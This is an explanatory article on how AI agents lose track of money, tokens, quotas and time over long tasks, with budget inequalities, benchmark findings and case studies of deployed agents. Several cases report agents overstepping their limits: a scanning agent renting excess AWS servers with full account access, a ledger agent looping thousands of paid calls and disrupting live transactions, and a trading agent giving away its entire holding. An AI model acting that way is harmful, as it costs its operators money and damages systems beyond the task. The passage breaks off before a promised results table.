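# Resource accounting failures in AI agents that take many steps

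## How can every step pass while the whole sequence fails?

In a resource accounting failure, an AI agent fails at a long task because it runs out of something limited, such as money, computing allowance or time. This happens when the agent miscounts the resource, misreads it or keeps none back for the remaining steps. Each action can still have been acceptable when the agent took it.

An agent here is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, is typical. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either a reply or a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software carries out, such as running a program or searching for a flight. Each turn of the loop is a step, and all the steps for one task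 make up a sequence.

Every step costs money, even one that achieves nothing, because providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. They charge by the token, a fragment roughly the length of a short word. The model's input also grows as the conversation does. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which can fill the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads all of it every time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about five million over a hundred, though providers may charge less for text they have cached.

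*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this internal budget, which the agent's computation uses up, from the external budget of money, time and inventory, which its actions use up. A hotel search draws mainly on the internal budget, while a booking draws on both.

### Two inequalities

Many safeguards look at one step at a time. For spending, the usual per-step check is

c_t ≤ m

where c_t is the cost of step t and m is the most that any one step may cost. Finishing the task within budget takes a stronger condition:

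C_(t−1) + c_t + R_t ≤ B

Here C_(t−1) is everything spent before this step, R_t is the least it will cost after this step to finish the work or safely undo it, and B is the whole budget. A cumulative check adds the cost of this step to C_(t−1). R_t requires a reserve, which is money held back for steps that still have to happen.

A per-step check limits the total only if something also limits the number of steps. If each of n steps can use up to m, the total can reach n × m. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that buys office supplies under limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, which all pass but total $270. They argue that making a step-level monitor more accurate would not catch this, because no single step determines the total. Their paper reports no experiment, but this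 point hardly needs one, since it concerns which numbers the check receives, and a check that receives the running total is already cumulative.

R_t here is the least that the run could still use. Lin and colleagues use R for what a run actually goes on to use, which is known only once the run is over. If finishing is the only acceptable ending and the second inequality fails, no continuation can finish within budget. If the inequality holds, at least one continuation can, though the agent may not take it.

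An agent that applies the test at every step, and refuses any step that fails, will always have enough left to finish. R_t equals the amount used by the most economical suitable next step plus the amount still needed after it, so whenever one step passes, there is a next step that also passes. This guarantee holds only if the amount each step uses doesn't change and R_t is known, but for most real tasks R_t is an estimate.

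### A trip that costs $35 too much

Suppose an AI agent is booking a trip with a budget of $1,000 and a limit of $400 per purchase. The trip requires a flight, a hotel, an event ticket and a $45 fee, which is due last. The prices below are the lowest available.

| Step | Price | Within $400? | Running total | Running total plus costs still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $380 | Yes | $380 | $1,035 |
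| Hotel | $390 | Yes | $770 | $1,035 |
| Ticket | $220 | Yes | $990 | $1,035 |
| Fee | $45 | Yes | $1,035 | $1,035 |

All four prices pass the per-step check, but after three purchases the agent has $10 left and cannot pay the fee. A running total without a reserve detects the problem only at the fourth step, after the money is spent. The full inequality fails at the first step, the flight, because 0 + 380 + 655 = 1,035, which exceeds the budget. The trip was therefore infeasible before the agent bought anything.

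A rule-of-thumb reserve would reduce the loss in this example, but the user still could not complete the trip. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests holding back 10–15% of a budget that several agents share, to cover coordination and unexpected costs. Holding back 10% here would leave $900 to spend and block the ticket purchase. The user would then have a flight and a hotel booking, but only $230 left to cover the remaining $265 in costs.

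Could an agent notice the problem in advance? Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, built a travel-planning benchmark that includes 89 tasks whose budget lies below the cheapest possible trip. Another 178 tasks are impossible for other reasons, such as a flight route that does not exist. The right answer to any of them is a refusal that names the correct cause. GPT-5.6 gave it on 97.0% of the impossible tasks, and the weakest of the 15 agents on 23.2%. So a strong model can often recognise an impossible request when it can look up prices before it commits to anything. An agent that buys as it goes has already given up part of that advantage. (GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the feasible tasks, but the main obstacle was travellers' unstated needs, not arithmetic.)

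A budget that is sufficient at the start can also become insufficient partway through a task. *Aegis* (2025) describes tests in which agents had 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, and the researchers had verified that every task could be solved within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens still accounted for 45% of the failures in retail tasks and 83% in customer-records tasks. The paper attributes this to bulky tool outputs and repeated queries, so the results are better evidence that internal budgets run out mid-task than that agents miscount them.

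### When a step cannot be taken back

Whether the travel agent can retreat depends on what it has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions by how far somebody can undo them:

- Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Deleting a newly created file reverses its creation exactly.
- Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee compensates for the booking without quite reversing it.
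- A settled payment has no remedy, or none at a tolerable price.

Tokens and time already spent are gone in every case.

A step's price is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Atomix* (2026) points out that a refund can reverse a charge, but nothing can unsend an email. If the travel agent first emails a hotel to accept its no-cancellation terms, the email costs a fraction of a cent and would pass a check on its price, but it commits the user to $390.

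This is why R_t covers undoing as well as finishing, and the two give different guarantees. If all three purchases were fully refundable, undoing them would cost nothing, the inequality would hold through the ticket purchase, and the agent could stop at the fee and get $990 back. The user would have no trip but would keep the money. If the flight is non-refundable, the agent loses that option at the first purchase and can only reserve for the cost of finishing. Whoever sets the budget has to specify which ending is acceptable, because a system that guarantees only that it can undo its steps may start many tasks it cannot complete.

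### Ways to get the sum wrong

Each kind of error below damages a particular term of the inequality.

| Error | Example | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No running total | The agent compares each purchase with $400 and never adds them up | C is missing |
| Stale or misread balance | It plans the hotel against a $1,000 balance that does not yet show the flight | C is too low |
| Omitted costs | It budgets $220 for a ticket and forgets a $15 card fee | c or R is too low |
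| No reserve | It spends $990 with a $45 fee still to come | R is missing |
| Wrong units | It reads $130 a night as the price of a three-night stay | c or R is off by a factor |
| Several workers on one budget | Two workers each see $500 left, and each spends $400 | Each worker's C leaves out the other's spending |

An agent can easily use the wrong units because prices in a single plan are quoted in different ways. The instructions in *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark for planning agents, quote taxis per vehicle, attraction tickets per person and hotels per room per night. If a taxi carries four passengers and the fare is 100 yuan, five travellers need two taxis and pay 200 yuan. An agent that just adds up the quoted prices gets a total too low to cover the trip, even if its addition is correct.

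Omitted costs are often the costs of failure. An agent that needs five attempts at a call may pay for all five, and a failed blockchain transaction still incurs its fee. In *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of agent budget overruns, retry loops form the largest group, with 27 of 110 entries. Accounting rules can also hide these costs. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) charges its experimental agents only for successful tool calls and output tokens. This works for comparing search methods, but it would understate a bill that also includes input tokens. The exact cost of the next model call can't be recorded in advance because, as Ye and Tan point out, the token count is known only after the call ends, so the c_t in the inequality has to be an upper estimate.

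A balance can also change after a correct check. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance workflow that refers any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check, so the account proceeds without referral at $285,000. An agent with a budget has the same problem when a price rises between approval and payment.

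Workers can overspend a shared budget even when each one's arithmetic is right. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) splits a trip among planners that work on different days in parallel, and notes that independent planners may overspend the common budget. Its system therefore separates checking an action, which changes nothing, from committing it, which tests the budget and records the spending in one indivisible operation. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly separates a preflight check, which rejects an operation that cannot fit but holds no quota, from a reservation, which, before the operation starts, sets aside the most it could use. In the table's example, both workers can pass a preflight check for $400 against the same $500. If the first worker has already reserved its $400, only $100 is available to the second.

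Kurady and colleagues would not count all of these as compositional violations. They exclude stale data and race conditions (faults in the timing of simultaneous work), and keep the term for workflows in which every component behaves correctly. "Resource accounting failure" is a wider term that also covers stale data and race conditions, because in both cases the agent acts on a wrong count of what it has left.

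### Resources that run down, refill or simply pass

Money decreases as an agent spends it, unless somebody adds more. Gas, the unit Ethereum-type blockchains use to measure and charge for computation, is also gone once a transaction has used it. For resources like these, the budget after a step is the budget before it minus what the step used. Li and colleagues track two such budgets, one for tokens and one for tool calls, and have the agent follow whichever has the smaller share left. An agent with 80% of its tokens but 10% of its tool calls left should behave as though it had 10% left.

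Rate limits cap calls or tokens per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of the documentation for its models, describes capacity that replenishes continuously up to a maximum, so an agent that exhausts it can usually recover by waiting, unlike one that has run out of money. A limit may apply over a shorter period than the one stated. For example, 60 requests a minute may in practice mean one request a second, so a burst of ten can fail even though the minute's total is far below 60. Anthropic also sets these limits for a whole organisation, so one agent's calls can use up capacity that another was relying on.

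An agent can stop spending money by doing nothing, but its deadline still gets closer. Ye and Tan therefore treat duration as a separate constraint, alongside the budgets for tokens, calls and dollars. Time can also change R_t without any action by the agent. For example, a hotel that allows free cancellation until 6 p.m. becomes non-refundable at 6:01.

Limits on different types of resources interact. Suppose an agent has 300 calls to make, a limit of 60 a minute and three minutes left. Even if it starts with a full minute's allowance, the remaining 240 calls need four more minutes. It will miss the deadline with money left in its budget, because waiting, the normal remedy for a rate limit, uses up the time. Lin and colleagues built a warehouse simulation around such interactions, with separate budgets for dollars, weeks and storage space. More stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse,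 and borrowing provides cash this month but requires repayments later. The inequality has to hold for each resource separately, since having dollars left over does not add storage space.

### Overspending that is not a miscount

An agent can run up a large bill without losing count, often because nobody set a limit. Ye and Tan open with a research system in which two agents sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no stop conditions and no budget limits, so there was no B for the spending to exceed. In the travel example, the $45 fee would have gone through on a card without a cap, leaving the user $35 over the intended budget.

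An agent can also do more than its user asked. If the travel agent had a budget of $1,200 and added $60 of insurance that nobody wanted, the total would be $1,095 and every inequality above would hold. The purchase would still be wrong because it fell outside the task.

One test is to imagine the same run with a perfect, current account of every resource and an agent that acts on it. If the failure disappears, it was a miscount. If the agent carries on because no limit tells it when to stop, the fault is a missing cap. If the objection is to what the agent bought, the fault is one of authority. Real cases are not always this easy to classify, and one incident can involve two of these faults. When two people independently assigned Khan's 110 entries to causes such as retry loops, missing budget controls and shared budgets, they agreed only moderately.

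## What has gone wrong with deployed agents?

The clearest public example of a miscount by a deployed agent is from February 2026, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency and instead gave away its whole holding of one asset, worth several hundred thousand dollars on paper. Three other cases from 2026 ended in large or unexpected bills, but in each, a missing spending limit explains the bill at least as much as a miscount does.

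### The $300 gift that emptied a wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced on 20 February that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and the goal of turning it into $1 million. He also gave it an X account and access to trading software. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named LOBSTAR after the agent and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet, so the agent now held about 52 million LOBSTAR that it had not bought.

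It also developed a habit. When people on X begged it for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the purchase to one of them and post something condescending about it. Pash tells the rest under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

1. A tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit got into the conversation history. The provider then rejected every request that included this history, and the agent stood still for more than six hours.
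2. Pash started a new session, which cleared the conversation. The agent's files survived, including its personality and long-term notes, but it had never written its LOBSTAR balance to a file.
3. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million.
4. Someone on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus.
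5. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR.
6. It then checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and took them all for the purchase it had just made.
7. It sent all of them to the stranger.

OpenClaw had a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. When a conversation nears its maximum length, the software prompts the agent to save anything important to disk, then replaces older messages with a summary. This conversation crashed before reaching that point. Pash tried to trigger the summary by hand, but that required a successful call to the model, which the faulty history prevented.

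Pash puts most of the weight on the lost memory. The order of steps 5 and 6 seems at least as important. The blockchain recorded the agent's balance throughout, so a single reading before the purchase would have returned 52 million, and an agent with no memory at all could have made the gift safely. (His account is also slightly unclear on what the agent had lost. He writes that knowledge of the balance existed only in the dead session, yet the agent could read enough of that session's transcript to recover its habits.)

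### Subtracting one balance from the other

Let H_before be the number of tokens in the wallet just before the purchase and H_after the number just after it. The number bought is

bought = H_after − H_before

The agent sent H_after, the wallet's entire token balance after the purchase. This equals the number of tokens bought only if the wallet was empty before the purchase. Suppose it held 52,400,000 tokens and the $300 bought another 50,000. H_after would then be 52,450,000, and an agent that sent only the 50,000-token increase would keep the original 52,400,000.

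Subtracting the balance before a purchase from the balance after it also works when the purchase fails, because the difference is zero and the agent sends nothing. An agent that sends its whole balance would empty the wallet without having bought anything. However, subtraction also counts any tokens that arrive from somebody else between the two readings. The agent can avoid this error by using the record of the purchase transaction, which lists what that trade brought in.

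Even without a first reading, the agent could have noticed that 52 million LOBSTAR was about a thousand times too many. At the prices implied by press reports, $300 would have bought between 36,000 and 63,000.

In the earlier inequalities, the faulty term is c_t, the cost of the step. The agent valued the transfer at about $300 when it was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. On the trip in the previous section, by contrast, every purchase really was below the limit. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked this one, provided that ordinary software calculated the value instead of relying on the agent's figure. So Pash had also left out a cap, which is why the mistake was so expensive. But the miscount caused the mistake, since an agent with a correct account of its holdings would have sent $300 and carried on.

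### Was it a decimal error?

BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) gives a competing explanation to Pash's. Citing unnamed analyses, it attributes the loss to a decimal error in an older version of OpenClaw that made the agent confuse 52,439 LOBSTAR, worth about 4 SOL, with 52.4 million. That would be a units error, by a factor of 1,000.

Such errors happen because blockchains store amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, and software has to know how many decimal places to put back. SOL has nine and many Solana tokens have six, so a program that confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of exactly 1,000. The price at the time is also consistent with this explanation, since $320 would have bought roughly 38,000 to 67,000 LOBSTAR, a range that includes 52,439.

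A decimal error doesn't easily explain why the transfer emptied the wallet. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* puts the number of tokens sent at 52.439 million, and the reports agree that this was the agent's entire holding. If a decimal error were to blame, the agent's balance would have had to match 1,000 times the intended gift to five digits by chance. Pash's account, that the agent mistook its whole balance for its latest purchase, would explain the empty wallet. It seems more likely that somebody calculated the supposed intended gift of 52,439 tokens afterwards by dividing the amount sent by 1,000. Pash mentions an outdated version of OpenClaw, but he connects it with the crash, not with decimal places.

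The two explanations require different fixes. Subtracting one balance from the other would not correct a units error, because both balances and their difference would be wrong by the same factor.

Pash's version is the better supported, but it is still a developer's reconstruction of his own agent's mistake, and his post includes no log of the turn in which the agent decided what to send. The agent's own comments are little help. SolanaFloor reports that the agent posted about having tried to send a beggar $4, when the man had asked for 4 SOL, worth about eighty times as much. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and trading fees from the attention had reportedly lifted the wallet above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. None of this is evidence that Pash staged the transfer, but the blockchain can't rule that out because it doesn't record why the transfer was made.

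### $250,000, $450,000 or $40,000

Reported losses differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the reported token counts are nearly the same. DEXTools and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog both put the loss at about $250,000. Dividing each reported loss by 52.4 million tokens gives the implied price per token.

| Figure | Source | What it measures | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
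| $250,000 | DEXTools, ForkLog | Value on paper | 0.48 cents |
| $441,000 | SolanaFloor | Value on paper at the time of the transfer | 0.84 cents |
| $450,000 | Pash | Rough value on paper | 0.86 cents |
| $40,000 | SolanaFloor | What the recipient got for the tokens | 0.08 cents |
| $550,000 | SolanaFloor | Value on paper after the story spread | 1.05 cents |

BlockEden.xyz reports that the price rose 190% as traders responded to the publicity. A 76% rise would be enough to turn $250,000 into $441,000, so the reports may differ only because the outlets looked up the price at different times.

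The recipient got only $40,000, about 9% of the tokens' value on paper, because he sold them all within about fifteen minutes, and in a market with few buyers each sale lowers the price of the next. The agent would also have received far less than the paper value if it had tried to sell the tokens in one go that day, so "lost $450,000" overstates what Pash could have turned into cash. The number of tokens is a steadier measure of the mistake, and the agent gave away about a thousand times as many as it intended.

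### Fifteen thousand attempts to repair one record

The next case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article for the news site Help Net Security, brought the case to a wider audience. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it step by step.

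A global financial-services company, unnamed in the published accounts, had an agent that found and resolved discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent could both read and change the company's internal billing databases. When it came across a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker that databases use for missing data, it called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent then tried to force a correction in a loop with no limit. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

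These figures work out at about $3.30 a call and at least four calls a second. Many of the calls probably ran in parallel, since a $3 model call usually takes much longer than a quarter of a second. A limit of $5 per call would have let the average call through, but a limit of $500 on the total would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, within 36 seconds at the average rate.

This was probably not mainly a miscount. Nothing in the published story suggests that the agent had a wrong figure for its spending, or any figure at all, and it had no limit on when to stop. Even if it had kept a perfect running total, it would have had no limit to compare with $10,000 or $20,000. A better account might have exposed the fault in R_t, the cost of the remaining work. If the repair could not succeed, no amount of money would have finished the job, and the only affordable option was to leave the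 record alone and call a person, which would have cost almost nothing.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that the agent had no limit that would halt it and that it should have stopped when a tool failed. He goes too far in saying that no adversarial testing would have caught the problem. Testers who feed an agent deliberately damaged records before it goes live have a fair chance of finding a loop like this one. He also rightly points out that the agent could write directly to live financial data, a problem that has little to do with resource accounting. A spending cap would have shortened the loop, but the agent could still have disturbed transactions it had no need to touch. An agent allowed only to propose corrections would have wasted money without changing any data.

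### Five large servers for a $5 job

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators for help joining. Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. It said it couldn't register the normal way because its instructions forbade it to write code in shared repositories. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, would expire. The administrators pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request.

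InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent whose key gave it full access to its operator's AWS account. The agent decided to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It rented five servers, each with 48 processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, and equipment to spread the load between them. It then reapplied its deployment template (a file that tells AWS what to set up) several times, which duplicated all of this. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894, or 29% of the bill. The community estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the work.

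The first of the agent's two mistakes was to order far too much. Five servers gave it 112.5 gigabits per second, more than five times its own target, and one would have been enough (two with a spare). The target itself made little sense, because most of DN42's members run their part of the network on small rented servers. The agent misjudged what the task needed, which an agent can do even when it knows its budget perfectly.

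The duplicates come closer to a resource accounting failure. If the agent believed that each new deployment replaced the last, it had lost track of what it was renting, much as Lobstar Wilde had lost track of what it owned. Checking a list of running servers before each deployment would have revealed the earlier copies. If the agent knew that the copies were accumulating, it was spending without a limit. In either case, its operator had not set a spending limit.

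A limit based on the bill would have come too late anyway. According to InfoQ, AWS billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind use, and AWS budget alerts rely on the same data. A cumulative check that took C, the amount already spent, from the bill could have allowed one deployment after another because the recorded total was still close to zero. To get a current figure, the agent or its operator would have needed to multiply the number of running servers by their hourly price. The server count was available, since AWS logs each launch within minutes.

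The bill may overstate the agent's own errors, because some members of the network were apparently trying to run up its costs. One section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving Amazon's network, for which Amazon charges), and another is about tarpits, traps that keep a program busy with endless junk. Lan Tian also warns that the chat logs in the post may have been regrouped or had unrelated discussion removed. In those logs, the operator concludes that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and restricted participation to real people.

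InfoQ pairs this story with another case of an unexpectedly large bill. A three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models. Delayed billing hid both problems, but the second was caused by theft rather than an agent's accounting error.

### A wallet that refilled itself

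Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, saw on his AI usage dashboard that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins paid for the tokens from a prepaid wallet, which charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of his staff needed approval to exceed their limits, but he had no limit.

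An empty prepaid wallet is a crude but effective cap. Automatic refilling removes it, and it also makes the balance a poor guide to spending. The amount spent is

spent = starting balance + refills − current balance

If the user starts with $1,000, receives one refill of $1,000 and has $400 left, they have spent $1,600. Someone who looked only at the balance and didn't know about the refill would think they had spent $600. Lobstar Wilde made the same kind of mistake when it inferred what had come in from a single balance.

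However, nothing suggests that Jenkins's agent was tracking its spending and miscounted, so the fault was a missing cap. Jenkins blames the agent's mistakes for much of the waste, but he says he also encouraged it until the project had drifted in a direction he didn't want. Lichtenberg mentions a far larger bill at Amazon, which reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps.

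### How far to trust the incident record

Public incident databases can get the cause wrong even for a famous case, so they may be an unreliable guide to how common miscounts are. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the Lobstar Wilde case as *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*. Its AI-generated summary attributes the transfer to a misinterpreted request for a small donation. According to Pash, the agent understood the request well enough to buy about the right amount but misread its own balance. A researcher who tallied causes from such entries would count this case as a failure of language comprehension and might conclude that agents need to follow requests more closely, which would not have prevented the loss.

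To establish why an agent failed, an investigator needs to know when it read its balance, what figure it received and what it wrote before it acted. It would be even better to rerun the same model from the same starting point, with and without the earlier balance in view. Researchers can do this in simulated businesses, where software logs every step. For deployed agents, outsiders usually get only a total, a date and someone's explanation. In the Lobstar Wilde case, unusually, anyone can check the amounts on the blockchain, but outsiders still have to rely on Pash's account of the agent's reasoning.

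The publicly reported cases are also an unusual sample. Lobstar Wilde was funny, and people who held its token gained from the attention. The DN42 story comes from a member of the community that the agent had bothered, and Jenkins chose to tell his own story. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, so the problem isn't confined to a few anecdotes. But Cyera sells software for supervising agents, and a count of failures gives no rate without a count of successful runs. Surveys of companies give rates but don't isolate this kind of failure. In one by WitnessAI, which Lichtenberg cites, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure doesn't separate agents that lost track of their resource use from employees who used AI more than planned.

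Public reports are probably skewed most towards failures that produce large bills. If an agent with a firm $100 limit loses count, it wastes at most $100 and is unlikely to make the news. The same mistake without a limit can cost thousands. Publicity therefore favours cases where the limit was missing, whatever else went wrong in them, and would do so even if miscounts were far more common than missing limits. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task is even less likely to make the news, because it leaves behind unfinished work and a bill of the expected size. Such failures were common in the *Aegis* tests.

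## Why do agents lose track of totals, quotas and deadlines?

An agent may miscount because it does the arithmetic wrong, loses a figure it once had, or never receives the figure. Experiments can distinguish these causes, but incident reports rarely can. Each cause needs a different remedy. A calculator fixes bad arithmetic and a written record fixes forgetting, but neither helps an agent that lacks a clock or can't see what other agents are using.

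### How small errors add up

The simplest quantity to follow is a running total. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

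H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

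The formula counts a run as a failure after any error, which is stricter than most budgets require. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases of $10 and has a 1% chance of forgetting to record each one. Its final total will be exactly right only 37% of the time, but on average it will leave out $10 of the $1,000, and a reserve of $50 would nearly always cover the gap. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Lobstar Wilde's figure was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, which no sensible reserve would have covered.

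An agent's errors are often not independent. Suppose an agent misreads a price in one run out of 100, repeats the mistake at every step of that run, and makes no other errors. Its accuracy per step is 99%, and 99% of its runs are perfect. An agent that rereads its bank balance can also recover from a mistake, which the formula rules out. But accuracy may fall as a run gets longer, and then the formula overestimates the chance of success.

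### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and replied with the new total. The list stayed in view, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge.

The main test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every turn, its accuracy per turn would be at most about 95.5%.

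To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. By turn 100, models were less accurate than at the start even when all the earlier totals were correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy because of length, but they still self-conditioned.

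Self-conditioning makes an agent that has already miscounted more likely to miscount again, so recovery is harder. It doesn't change the agent's chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after a first error.

The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total. They struggled to carry a changing figure forward from turn to turn, especially while also looking things up. Arithmetic and missing information were therefore not the main cause, and it wasn't quite lost memory either, since the previous total was in the model's own last message.

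Reasoning before each answer largely solved the problem. With reasoning, Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Another version of the test gave the model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning failed beyond about six. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so a leading model should rarely get a simple sum wrong today. An agent can also use a spreadsheet to do the adding.

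Asking a model to check its work helped less than showing it only its most recent turns. When told to verify the old total before adding to it, Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, because the checks took up so much text. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while recalculating. Showing only recent turns suits a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs from earlier ones, but it would be risky for an agent that has to remember a fee due next week.

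### Closing the books

A spreadsheet adds correctly, but the agent still has to enter the right items, and bookkeeping tests whether it does. At the end of each month, a bookkeeper compares the company's records with its bank statements, corrects any differences and settles a closing balance, which becomes the next month's opening balance. If an agent overlooks a $400 invoice in January, every later balance is wrong by $400, even if the agent does the rest of the work correctly.

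Models are less accurate at month-end closing, which involves many steps and exceptions, than at recording single transactions. ERP News reports that their accuracy falls to around 50% on closing. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports that Grok 4.5, the best of 42 models, scored 84.2% on a broader accounting test. DualEntry sells accounting software and designed the test itself, so the score is weak evidence of how well an agent would close a real company's books.

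For the benchmark in Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, more than 40 accounting professionals wrote tasks set in fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Faulty reasoning was the primary cause of 79.2% of failures for Fable 5, 75.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.1% for Muse Spark 1.1. Sometimes a model found a discrepancy early, then left it out of its final journal entry or contradicted it. Mercor concludes that better retrieval alone would not solve this, which makes sense because the model had already found what it needed.

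This looks like the running-sum problem in a more realistic setting, because the agent receives the right figure but doesn't carry it into its final accounts. The percentages probably overstate how often this happens, because the "reasoning" category is broad and could include an agent that remembers every figure but applies the wrong accounting rule. The test also can't show how far an early mistake spreads over a year, because it covers each company at only a single month-end.

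### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses do run for long enough. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

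Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 at the end of its five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, reached $844. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, and Sonnet sold nothing in at least one of its runs.

Some failures were miscounts of stock. In Sonnet's shortest run, it assumed an order had arrived when it was still on its way, and told its helper to fill the machine with goods that weren't there. In its most profitable run, it kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it had stock in storage. Sonnet could have avoided both mistakes, because the simulation sent an email when goods arrived and Sonnet had a tool for checking its storage. In the terms used earlier, it relied on a stale count in the first case and an incomplete one in the second.

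Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run went wrong and when the agent's context window filled up, and they conclude that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. That conclusion seems a little too strong. The finding shows that a full window didn't trigger the collapse, but an agent could still have lost track of a particular order or price once it left the window. Notes help only if the agent reads them, and Sonnet wrote long daily summaries that it never retrieved.

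Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the first version. The agent now runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent does have better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so the results aren't directly comparable with the first version's.

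Most of the scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

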